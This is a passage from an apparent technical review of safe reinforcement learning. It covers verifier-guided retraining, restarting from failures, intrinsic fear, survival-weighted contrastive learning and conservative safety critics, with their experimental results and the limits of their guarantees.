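| MountainCar: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, VESPA added about 29 proved steps and the control about 21, so most of the improvement did not depend on the counterexamples. The counterexamples' clearest benefit was speed. VESPA reached a mean of 85 proved steps after two rounds of practice (200,000 simulator steps), while the control needed ten rounds. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs of runs and behind in 5.

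The final figures are lower bounds because 40 of the VESPA runs and 26 of the control runs ended when the verifier ran out of memory. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps. Some of the violations were probably false alarms. When König and colleagues divided the troublesome part of the starting region into 16 smaller boxes, the verifier got past the original failure point in 16 of 21 cases. So a policy could gain proved steps partly by becoming easier to verify, not only by becoming safer.

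Retraining also lowered the mean return, from 496 to 423 with VESPA and to 477 with the control. The median with VESPA was still 492, so most policies did nearly as well as before and a few became much worse. König and colleagues suggest that the agents did worse because practice episodes stopped at step 200, while the score covers 500 steps. The control had the same limit, so it can't fully explain VESPA's larger drop, although VESPA's episodes were even shorter when they started partway through.

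### MountainCar

In MountainCar, a weak car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. König and colleagues call a policy safe if it provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Nothing in this task is dangerous, so the result is evidence about reliability rather than about avoiding accidents.

At first, the policies provably reached the goal from an average of 56% of the starting regions. VESPA produced a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, and the control did so in 46. In the 42 pairs where both succeeded, VESPA needed an average of 2.2 rounds and the control 2.7. The advantage is modest. It may also be partly luck, since almost all of the difference in complete proofs came from the unpruned trees (27 to 21) rather than the pruned ones (26 to 25), and pruning doesn't change what a policy does.

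Tracing back also matters less here. The program goes all the way back to the start, because whether the car makes it out depends heavily on its first moves. In practice, the agent starts half its episodes from positions for which the proof still fails.

### Restarting from failures that have already happened

VESPA's verifier needs the environment's equations, so the agent's own record of accidents is an easier source of failures. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) collect regions around violations that happened during training and start some later episodes there.

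When the agent enters an unsafe state, the program takes the state one step earlier and turns each of its numbers into a small range. For a robot that measures distances with a laser, for example, a reading of 0.03 becomes the range 0.03–0.08. Together, these ranges form a region of similar states. If the new region is close to one already in the collection, the program merges the two so that a frequent type of accident doesn't dominate the collection. Each new episode starts in one of these regions with probability ε and in a random state otherwise. The value of ε falls during training, so the agent gradually returns to the ordinary task.

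This approach can stop the agent from repeating a failure, but it cannot find one before it happens. Marzari and colleagues combined ε-retrain with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that increases the penalty for violations while the agent exceeds its limit. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, the share of training steps on which the agent broke its constraint fell from 57% to 4%. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it fell from 33% to zero. The agents without ε-retrain also met their limits by the end of training, and they earned more reward, probably because breaking the limit early had let them explore more.

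The other two tasks went less well. For a robot finding its way around obstacles, the share only fell from 46% to 44%, though the agent became better at reaching its goals. For an agent managing a power grid, it rose from 44% to 59%. Starting an episode in a grid that is about to fail may cause more failures. Starting one step before a failure may also be too late for some systems, such as the car that is going too fast to brake.

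Marzari and colleagues also used a verifier, but only to evaluate the finished navigation policies. In three regions where collisions had happened, they computed the share of states in which each policy would choose a speed that leads to a collision. In the worst region for PPO, ε-retrain lowered the share from 0.59% to 0.22%. With TRPO, a different training algorithm, the share in that region was slightly higher with ε-retrain (1%) than without it (0.8%).

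A record of accidents can also replace the hand-written list of bad actions that Introspection Learning needs. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) turn each collision into a rule that forbids repeating the robot's action in similar states. Their program then draws 10,000 random states covered by each rule and penalises the agent according to how often its policy would break the rule. In robot navigation, this gave higher returns and fewer violations than hand-written rules.

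Testing can find failures without equations or a list of bad actions. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, compare pairs of states in which any solution to the harder state also works for the easier one. If the policy repeatedly does worse in the easier state, it must be making a mistake there, and the trainer adds that state to the starting points for training. Across six simple games and driving tasks, this reduced the number of mistakes clearly in two and slightly in two, and gave mixed results in the other two. Eniser and colleagues warn that an agent can forget the ordinary task while practising on its mistakes, and can overfit when it has only a few to practise on.

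### Training neural networks on what the verifier cannot prove

The same idea can work for neural networks, with different mathematics. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, divide the starting states into a grid and use a verifier to compute bounds on where the policy could be after one step, then two, and so on. Whenever the bounds for a grid cell overlap the unsafe region, they add the overlap to the training loss. Their environment is also a neural network, so they can calculate how changing each policy weight would shrink the overlap. To save memory, this calculation covers only the last stretch of steps and starts from bounds already computed for the earlier ones. They also store the regions that came close to the unsafe region at earlier steps and keep training on them, so that training on later steps does not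 make the policy unsafe at earlier ones. When one policy can't cover all the starting states, they train separate policies for the remaining cells.

The method produced safety proofs covering 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps of driving among moving obstacles and 50 steps of flying a simulated drone in two dimensions. For policies trained with five other safe-learning methods, the longest proof in any of these tasks covered 14 steps. For a drone in three dimensions, whose state has 12 numbers, the proof covered only 15 steps, compared with 4 for the best of the other methods. In one task, lane following, the safer policy earned a lower average reward, 214 compared with 383 for the best of the other methods.

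Wu and colleagues also sampled ten million starting states in each task and saw no failures over 500 steps. This is strong evidence, but a sample of that size would have about a 30% chance of missing a failure as rare as the one on CartPole (12 in 100 million).

Kresse and colleagues object to retraining because it changes the whole policy and can introduce new failures. VESPA deals with this by checking every new policy from scratch and discarding the ones that are worse. Their own method, ReachECO, doesn't retrain. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells with one action each. When the verifier finds a failure, ReachECO tries other actions at that step. If none leads to safety, it goes back one more step and tries again, so it doesn't need a fixed number of steps to look back. It changes the action only in the cells that need it. Kresse and colleagues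 used ReachECO to repair unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, docking and driving, though the repair can fail if the verifier's estimates are too loose.

Counterexamples can also improve the safety estimate. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes repairing the agent and its safety critic together. The critic replaces a safety calculation that takes a lot of computation, but it can be wrong about a new counterexample. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) trained a network to mark the states from which a simple backup controller will always stay safe. They compared a search that maps out whole regions of errors with one that draws random states and keeps the errors. For a pendulum, the regional search needed an average of 1,563 rounds of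 training to reach a proof, and the random search needed 1,934. For a robot arm with a six-dimensional state, the regional search succeeded after about 2,100 rounds, while the random search had not succeeded after 5,000. Random testing can therefore be enough for easy problems, but a more systematic search may be necessary once errors become hard to find by chance.

### How large a policy can a verifier handle?

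The answer depends on whether the verifier checks a single decision or a sequence. Many tools can check single decisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between eight teams on 25 benchmarks, which were not limited to policies. But the time needed to check even one decision can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

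*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares verification tools on simple, fully connected networks for tasks such as CartPole, Lunar Lander and aircraft collision avoidance. An exact method took an hour and three quarters to map every unsafe input of one aircraft network, while an approximate method found 90% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. On Lunar Lander, approximate methods took 12 to 85 seconds to map about three quarters of the unsafe inputs. These speeds would make it practical to check a policy many times during training, if the designers can accept some errors.

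Sequences are much harder to check. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, explain that the simplest way is to copy the network for each time step, so a 50-step check involves a network 50 times as large. Reachability analysis avoids the copies by passing boxes from one step to the next, but the boxes tend to get looser over successive steps.

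*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for checking neural controllers over time, and its 12 benchmarks show the scale of the problems. One is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, which makes ten decisions per second and has to keep its distance for five seconds. Another is a vehicle controller with a single layer of 500 neurons, checked for starting positions that vary by only 0.05 units in each direction. The report says that tools still cannot check very large networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also says that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and complex dynamics of autonomous systems.

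Marzari and colleagues also list kinds of policy that are still an open problem for verification, including networks with memory, transformers and teams of agents. Most of today's methods assume that a policy reacts only to the current state. A policy with memory can act differently in the same state depending on what happened before, so the verifier also has to account for the possible histories.

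### The accidents still happen, but in a simulator

VESPA needs equations that describe how the environment responds to each action. ε-retrain does not need these equations, but it needs a simulator that can put the agent in any chosen state. Neither method makes learning safer on a real machine, so they protect the machine only if the agent trains somewhere else first. König and colleagues do not report how many times their agents failed during training, but half of the episodes began in states from which the verifier predicted the current policy would fail. On a real cart, someone would have to set up a falling pole thousands of times and often let it drop.

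The proof also depends on the accuracy of the model. If a real cart has more friction than the equations assume, its states may leave the boxes that the verifier computed, and then the proof no longer applies. Designers can allow for some error by making the boxes larger, but this makes a proof harder to find.

Some evidence suggests that policies and proofs can carry over from simulation to real robots. Marzari and colleagues transferred their navigation policies to a small wheeled robot and found that the policy trained with ε-retrain took longer but safer routes in difficult spots where the ordinarily trained policy collided. Clement and colleagues proved their safety estimate correct for a simplified model of a one-tenth-scale racing car, then used it to override unsafe steering. In five runs in a more realistic simulator, with a steering delay and random disturbances, the car had no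 collisions, while the same car without the override crashed every time. It also avoided six obstacles on a real track that it had not seen before. The car braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the region covered by the proof, so its safety did not depend on the proof alone.

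## Intrinsic fear: penalising states that precede a catastrophe

With intrinsic fear, the agent records the states it passed through shortly before each catastrophe and trains a second network to recognise similar states. When it estimates the value of a move, it subtracts that network's output, a fear score between 0 and 1. The method does not need the list of bad actions that Introspection Learning requires, or the equations for the environment that VESPA requires. Lipton and colleagues proposed it in 2016, and by 2018 they had added two theorems and tests on Atari games. They accepted that the agent would fail at first and wanted it to stop repeating the same mistakes.

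### Training the fear model

The fear model takes a state and estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within k steps, where k is a set number called the fear radius. It is trained on states from the agent's own episodes. After a catastrophe, the program puts the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer and the earlier states into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states go into the danger buffer.

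Each time the agent acts, the program updates both the Q-function and the fear model. Half of the fear model's batch comes from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0. The learning target for the Q-function then becomes:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′)

Here d(s′) is the fear score of the new state, and the fear factor λ sets how much it counts. If the move ends in a catastrophe, there is no future value and the target is r − λ. In one experiment, λ was 40, so a fear score of 0.3 lowered the target by 12 points, the most the agent could earn in 12 steps. Q-learning also passes values back from each state to the ones before it, so moves that lead towards the danger zone lose value too.

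Early in training, almost every state is close to a catastrophe. In CartPole, the balancing task also used to test VESPA, an untrained agent drops the pole in fewer than 20 steps. With a radius of 20, every state then goes into the danger buffer, and Lipton and colleagues found that this made training diverge. They therefore increase the fear factor linearly from zero to its full value, over 1,000 steps in their simplest task and a million in CartPole. The agent has little protection during this phase, which is when it fails most.

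### Why a separate danger buffer helps against forgetting

Examples of falls are rare in a replay buffer, and the buffer eventually discards them. If a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains one fall, a random batch of 32 has about a 0.03% chance of including it. The danger buffer supplies 16 dangerous states to every batch of 32, however long ago the last catastrophe was, and the algorithm never deletes any of them.

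Recent evidence supports the idea that old data prevent forgetting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking layouts in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One agent, with a replay buffer of a million transitions, could still park in the first layout long after moving on to the second. It began to lose the skill at around step 1.25 million, when newer data were overwriting the old. An agent trained with PPO, which discards its data after each update, lost the skill soon after the first switch. The study tested only parking skills, but the same mechanism should apply to what an agent has learned about dangers. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that current safety methods also tend to forget a great deal when the environment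 changes.

The danger buffer protects only the fear model from forgetting. The Q-function can still forget, and the policy can still drift back towards catastrophic states. As it does, the agent enters states with high fear scores, which lower the learning targets while the agent can still avoid a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent scolding a child for running around with a knife, so that the child learns without having to stab anyone.

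Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of replaying past failures more often when training the Q-function, but it did no better than ordinary Q-learning. They don't explain why. It is possibly because replaying a failure directly corrects only the value of the final move, whereas the fear score penalises several of the steps leading up to it.

Permanent memory may also keep the agent too cautious in some states after it has improved. The labels record what happened to the agent, so a state it failed from early in training stays in the danger buffer even if a more skilled agent would handle it easily. Newer examples in the safe buffer can offset this, but only if the agent returns to similar states and survives.

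### Adventure Seeker and CartPole

Lipton and colleagues designed Adventure Seeker to show the forgetting problem in its simplest form. The agent stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. It moves 0.01 to the left or right at each step, plus random noise of about the same size, and its reward equals its position. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. A simple policy solves the task by moving right when the agent is below some threshold and left when it is above it.

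An ordinary deep Q-learning agent quickly found a policy close to this one. It then kept switching between that policy and one that always went right, and it continued to fall at a constant rate throughout training. An on-policy variant had the same problem, so off-policy learning was not the cause. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

CartPole was harder. Ordinary agents typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. When Lipton and colleagues first gave the fear model a short radius, some agents kept the pole up for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others did badly. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear score rose above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the more successful runs, the score was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably gave the agent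 a more gradual warning.

They therefore increased the radius to 20. A slightly tilted pole could then appear in the danger buffer after one episode and in the safe buffer after another, so the model learned intermediate scores for such states. With this radius, the agents had far fewer catastrophes than ordinary agents.

VESPA deals with the same problem by tracing each failure back through the environment's equations, whereas intrinsic fear requires designers to guess how much warning the agent needs and set the fear radius accordingly. If the radius is too short, the penalty comes when failure is already unavoidable, and if it is too long, harmless states count as dangerous.

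### Three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. They counted each lost life as a catastrophe.

In Seaquest, the player shoots fish underwater and has to surface for oxygen. Agents with intrinsic fear scored much higher than ordinary agents but lost lives at a similar rate. They seem to have had fewer catastrophes at first, then found a way of playing that earned more points but led to more deaths. The method allows this because a high enough reward can outweigh the fear penalty.

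The gains were larger in the other two games. In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and has to avoid colliding with them, agents with intrinsic fear did clearly better than ordinary agents. In Freeway, a chicken earns points only by crossing a busy road. Ordinary agents scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while those with intrinsic fear learned quickly, probably because the fear score gave them feedback at every step, long before their first successful crossing. This was the method's clearest gain in sample efficiency, although the ordinary agents had almost nothing to learn from in this game.

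### How much reward can fear cost?

Subtracting a fear score from the reward changes the task, so the best policy for the new task may earn less of the original reward. Lipton and colleagues bound this loss in their first theorem. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear score is zero outside the danger zone, and that some optimal policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in that zone. The best policy for the new task then loses at most λε in average reward per step.

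In the proof, the original optimal policy incurs a fear penalty of at most λε per step, so its score on the new task is at most λε below its original score. The best policy for the new task scores at least as well on that task. Because the penalty is never negative, that policy's original reward is at least as high as its score with the penalty, and so is at most λε below the original optimum.

This limit is more useful when ε is small. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and an optimal policy that spends 0.1% of its time in danger, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. If the policy spends 5% of its time in danger, the limit is 2, which is vacuous because no policy can lose more than 1 per step when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For this fear factor, the theorem is informative only if ε is below 2.5%.

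Some tasks will not meet that condition. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that earns more reward the closer it shaves, until just before it cuts the customer. The best policy for such a task might spend most of its time in the danger zone. The theorem also limits only the loss of reward, not the number of catastrophes during or after training.

A real fear model also makes mistakes. With λ = 40, false alarms that average 0.01 reduce the agent's reward by 0.4 per step. The second theorem allows for such errors and bounds the resulting loss with two terms. The first comes from the fear model's errors and shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The second arises if the agent plans with a lower discount factor than the task's. The lower discount factor stops the fear model's errors from adding up over many steps, but it also makes the agent undervalue later rewards, and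 more data do not reduce that loss.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. In the appendix, the upper limit on the fear model's average error is 3,200 × (V + log(1/δ)) / N, where V measures how complex the model can be, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and N is the number of examples. Even if V is 10, guaranteeing an average error below 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 4.2 million examples. The appendix also adds a term for policy changes between updates, because the fear model learns from states that the previous policy visited, and the next policy may visit different ones. This term becomes small only when the policy changes little between updates.

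### An agent must fail before it can fear

The danger buffer starts empty, so the fear model cannot help the agent avoid its first catastrophe, and it may not help with the first failure of each new kind. CartPole has four kinds of failure, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can leave the track at either end. A model trained only on poles falling to the left may not predict the other three.

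Because the fear score changes only the learning target, random exploration can still cause a fall. Later methods use similar estimates to veto individual actions. Lipton and colleagues warn that their method may fail when one action can cause a catastrophe from any state, because then no particular states precede it.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to make a new agent fear danger before it had failed. They recorded 38 short image sequences in which an agent approached a fatal spot and 38 in which it did not. A network compared the new agent's recent views with these examples and penalised the agent when its views resembled the dangerous ones. They tested the method in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D world in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and episodes last at most 150 steps.

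Ordinary agents lasted an average of 115 steps. Agents with the fear penalty lasted 129 or 135 steps when the network accepted a loose match to the supplied examples, but only 108 when it required a very close one. With or without the penalty, agents almost never reached the goal, and their average reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. The examples made the agents slightly more cautious without teaching them the task. Someone also had to steer an agent into danger to record the examples, although this could be done in a simulator.

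Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, keep the learning target but take the fear score from a world model. They also adjust the score's weight automatically, so that the penalty grows whenever average fear is above a chosen level.

### Safe-CRL: learning to survive from a one-bit signal

Safe-CRL, from *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), also trains a network to predict failure. Its only safety information is one bit that records whether the agent has just failed and ended the episode.

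The method builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach goals without a hand-designed reward. The program picks a state and action from a past run, along with a state that the agent reached later in the same run. It trains a network, the critic, to score the later state higher than states from other runs. The critic learns which goals tend to follow which actions, and the policy learns to pick actions that score highly for the current goal.

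Falls distort this process. A run that ends in a fall contains few later states, but the program gives them the same total weight as the hundreds of later states in a run without a fall. An action that throws the robot at the goal and leaves it on the ground can therefore score as well as one that gets it there safely. Early in training, when most runs end in falls, the agent may keep reinforcing the behavior that causes them.

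Li and colleagues correct this with a quantity they call survival mass:

Z(s, a) = Σ (1 − γ) γʰ⁻¹ × P(no failure within h steps)

The sum runs over all future steps h = 1, 2, 3, .... The survival mass Z is the probability that the agent has not yet failed at a randomly chosen future step, with nearer steps more likely to be chosen. With γ = 0.99, the chosen step is on average 100 steps ahead. Z is about 0.10 for a run with 10 more steps before a fall and about 0.63 for a run with 100 more.

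A small network learns to predict Z from yes-or-no examples. For each state and action, the program draws a random future step and checks whether the agent had failed by then. The policy then maximises

f(s, a, g) + log Z(s, a)

where f is the critic's score for reaching goal g. That score is also a logarithm, so adding log Z has the effect of multiplying the chance of reaching the goal by the chance of surviving. If one action has a survival mass of 0.10 and another has 0.63, the riskier action must look more than six times as good for reaching the goal before the policy prefers it. Safe-CRL also gives short runs less weight when it trains the critic.

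The tests included four tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues made falls more likely by making the ground slippery and weakening the robot's motors. In the two "pitfall" tasks, entering a hazard area also counted as failure. The baseline was Scaling-CRL, the same contrastive method without the corrections for survival.

| Humanoid task | Steps survived: Scaling-CRL | Steps survived: Safe-CRL | Steps at goal: Scaling-CRL | Steps at goal: Safe-CRL |
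|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 146 | 386 | 22 | 266 |
| U-Maze | 130 | 374 | 0.6 | 200 |
| Loop Pitfall | 121 | 638 | 14 | 493 |
| Big Pitfall | 112 | 647 | 8 | 474 |

With Safe-CRL, the robot survived about 2.6 to 5.8 times as long and reached the goal in a larger share of episodes. In Big Pitfall, that share rose from 31% to 67%. In some of the eight tasks with other robots, however, caution made the robot reach its goal less often. For example, a four-legged robot in a large maze survived 768 steps instead of 300, but reached its goal in 52% of episodes instead of 62%.

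Almost all of the improvement came from the log Z term. In a smaller version of the Humanoid Goal experiment, adding just that term raised survival from 114 steps to 397. Just reweighting the critic's training raised it to 146, and doing both raised it to 413.

Intrinsic fear scores a state and subtracts the result, multiplied by a hand-chosen weight, from the Q-function's learning target. Safe-CRL instead scores a state and an action together and adds the result directly to what the policy maximises. Its weight of 1 follows from the mathematics but isn't necessarily best for every purpose. When Li and colleagues tried a weight of 5, the agents generally survived longer, with mixed effects on reaching goals.

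The fear penalty is at most λ per step, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. The logarithm of Z has no lower limit, so an action that makes failure nearly certain gets a very large penalty. Safe-CRL also has no fear radius, because it gives less weight to survival at distant steps. But it has no danger buffer to keep old failures in its training data, and it covers only failures that end the episode.

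Robots trained with Safe-CRL still have to fail first. The figures in the table come from evaluation episodes, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the robots fell during training. Even a robot that always survived for 647 steps, the average for the final Big Pitfall policy, would fail more than 50,000 times in 100 million steps.

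## Conservative safety critics: estimating the chance of failure before each action

A safety critic estimates the probability of failure after a given action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses one as a shield that checks each action before the agent takes it, which intrinsic fear and Safe-CRL do not do. At every step, the agent draws an action from its policy and draws again if the critic's estimate of the risk is too high. Like those two methods, the critic also changes what the agent learns, in this case by limiting how the policy can change between rounds of training.

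As in Safe-CRL, the only safety information is one bit per step, which is 1 if the agent has just failed and ended the episode, and 0 otherwise.

### Learning risk from one bit

The bit changes only when the robot falls, but a useful estimate has to rise many steps earlier. The critic learns this by bootstrapping, in the same way that a Q-function learns about future rewards. Its learning target for an action is:

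c + (1 − c) γ Q_C(s′, a′)

Here c is the failure bit, s′ is the new state, a′ is an action the current policy would take there, and Q_C is the critic's estimate. If the action led straight to a fall, the target is 1. Otherwise, it is the estimate for the next step multiplied by the discount factor γ.

Suppose a robot trips, staggers and falls. At first, only its last action has a target of 1. Once the critic has learned to predict 1 for that action, the action before it gets a target of 0.99, then the one before that gets 0.98, and so on. An action that makes a fall certain 50 steps later ends up with an estimate of about 0.61.

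Designers therefore don't have to choose a fixed number of dangerous steps, as they do for the fear model. The critic can also combine evidence from different episodes. When a robot leans too far but recovers, its action still gets a high estimate if the same lean led to falls in other episodes. But errors also spread backwards to earlier steps, because most of the critic's training targets are based on its own estimates. With the discount, a certain fall 50 steps away gets the same score as a 61% chance of falling immediately, so the estimate isn't strictly a probability.

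Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) developed a similar critic at about the same time in *Learning to be Safe*, as part of a method called SQRL. They warn that data from an early, reckless policy can make a critic too pessimistic, because a cautious action may look dangerous if reckless actions followed it. They therefore train it on recent episodes in which the critic was already filtering the agent's actions.

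### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj and colleagues were more concerned that the critic would underestimate risk. A critic is least reliable for actions that are rare in its training data, and if it underestimates the risk of one, the filter allows it. They therefore added a term to the critic's training loss that raises the estimates for actions the current policy proposes and lowers them for actions in the replay buffer. The two effects cancel out for actions that are equally common in both. Actions that the policy now proposes often but that are rare in the buffer end up with higher estimates.

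The term comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed set of data that deliberately underestimates future reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse its sign so that it overestimates risk. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for every action, each update would set the entry to:

target + α × (policy's share ÷ buffer's share − 1)

The shares are how often the policy chooses that action in that state and how often the action appears in the buffer for that state. α sets the strength of the effect and was 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose the buffer shows a car accelerating half the time and braking half the time, but the current policy accelerates 60% of the time. The risk estimate rises by 0.1 for accelerating and falls by 0.1 for braking. Averaged over the current policy's actions, the estimate is 0.02 too high. The method therefore overestimates risk on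 average but can underestimate it for a particular action, which matters because the filter checks actions one at a time.

The experiments don't show how much the overestimation helps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues got nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and they didn't report results without the extra term.

### Using the estimate twice

An action passes the filter if its estimated risk is no higher than a threshold:

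ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the highest failure rate per episode that the designers will accept, and the recent failure rate comes from the previous round of training. The factor 1 − γ divides the remaining allowance among the agent's decisions. With γ = 0.99, future steps together carry as much weight as 100 undiscounted steps, so each decision gets a hundredth of the allowance.

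If the limit is 3% and the agent recently failed in 1% of episodes, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. A hundred decisions that each add that much risk would use up the remaining two percentage points. If the agent failed in 5% of episodes, the threshold is −0.0002, and no action passes because a probability can't be negative. The program draws up to 100 actions from the policy, and if none passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated chance of failure.

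A threshold of 0.0002 requires far more precision than a neural network is likely to have. In the car example, the conservative term alone moved the estimates by 0.1, or 500 times the threshold. The filter probably works mostly by ranking actions. The paper's description of the implementation also suggests this, because the program picks the action with the lowest estimate among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none do. If it always draws all 100 actions, the threshold has no effect on the choice.

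The filter can only choose from what the policy proposes. If the policy almost always accelerates, 100 draws may not include braking. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore also use the critic when they update the policy. The new policy should earn as much reward as possible while its estimated failure rate stays below χ. This estimate is the old policy's failure rate plus 100 times the average risk that the new policy's choices add per step. A penalty for risky actions increases when the estimate is above χ and decreases when it is below. A separate limit, δ, keeps each new policy close to the old one, because experience collected with the old policy is little help in judging a very different one.

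Filtering also affects which of the critic's errors get corrected. If the critic underestimates an action's risk, the agent may take the action, fail and learn from the accident. But the agent may never try an action whose risk the critic overestimates, so that error can remain. Srinivasan and colleagues reduce this problem by first training the critic where failures are tolerable. During this phase, the agent favors actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, which helps show whether the critic separates safe actions from unsafe ones in the right place.

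### What the guarantees require

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each policy update is at most:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ m/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the error in measuring the recent failure rate, which shrinks with more data, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the added risk. m is the largest difference, across all states, between the average risk of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. The last term is there because the new policy may visit different states, where the old policy's safety record is a poor guide.

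With the settings in the experiments (γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01), the last term is about 1,400 × m, so it adds less than one percentage point only if m is below 0.000007. An overestimate Δ can cancel this term if it is at least 14 times m. Before an update, the paper's only guarantee is that m is at most 2. If m were 2, Δ would have to exceed 28, but it can't exceed 2 because it is the gap between two differences in probability. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't give a useful limit on the failure rate in these experiments.

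The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the filter. This is false whenever all 100 draws fail and the agent takes the least risky one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore does not hold early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

Another of their theorems limits the total number of failures over T steps to a constant times √(|S||A|T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This limit grows more slowly than T, so failures become rarer as training continues. If the limit is 100 failures in the first 10,000 steps, it is 1,000 in the first million, whereas a constant failure rate would give 10,000. The theorem requires the designers to tighten χ in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of training rounds so far, but the main experiments kept χ fixed. It also requires the critic's overestimate to cancel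 the last term of the failure bound. The limit is finite only if there are finitely many states and actions, but the robots in the experiments had continuous positions and speeds.

### Five simulated tasks

In two of the five tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The agent or car started with 25 health points, lost one for every step in a trap and died at zero. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block across a table without toppling it, or without pushing it out of a marked area. In the fifth, a simulated four-legged robot, Laikago, had to walk without falling, starting from a controller that could already keep it standing.

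Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their method with four others. The first was an ordinary learning algorithm, and the second was the same algorithm with a 10-point penalty for failure. The third, constrained policy optimization, limits the expected number of failures when it updates the policy but does not filter individual actions. The fourth also had a safety critic, but it dealt with uncertainty by training 20 networks instead of deliberately overestimating risk.

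The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better rewards. Constrained policy optimization and the 20-network critic also got close to zero failures, but much later. The conservative critic therefore reduced accidents during training more than it improved the safety of the finished policy. The evidence is moderate, since each result comes from four random seeds and the 50% reduction is the best case.

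Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. But even with χ set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the critic's errors at the start of training. In the car task, they significantly reduced failures by adding 1,000 transitions, each labelled by whether the car was in a trap, to the replay buffer before training.

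Srinivasan and colleagues rely much more on earlier experience. They train the critic on an easier task where failures are tolerable, then use it to filter actions in a harder one. In a navigation task with lava pits on both sides of a bridge, agents fell into the lava in 1% of cases while learning the harder task. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. In a third task, where a robot hand turned a cube, the agent with the critic dropped the cube the fewest times, but an agent without it became better at turning the cube.

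The threshold matters a lot for a critic like this. In the lava task, the agent took the long way around with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares critics with the correct answer on a small problem. The critic trained with Srinivasan and colleagues' rule identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

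### Recovery RL: switching to a second policy

Drawing more actions doesn't help much if every action the policy proposes is dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies instead. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. If the critic's estimate for its proposed action is above a threshold, a recovery policy, trained only to lower that estimate, acts in its place. The algorithm then trains the task policy as if its own proposed action had led to the outcome, because agents rarely completed the task without this relabelling.

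Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic and the recovery policy before the agent starts its task, and both keep learning during the task. They collect the initial data by deliberately causing failures, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. They test two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network that directly outputs a low-risk action, and the other uses a learned world model to plan several steps ahead.

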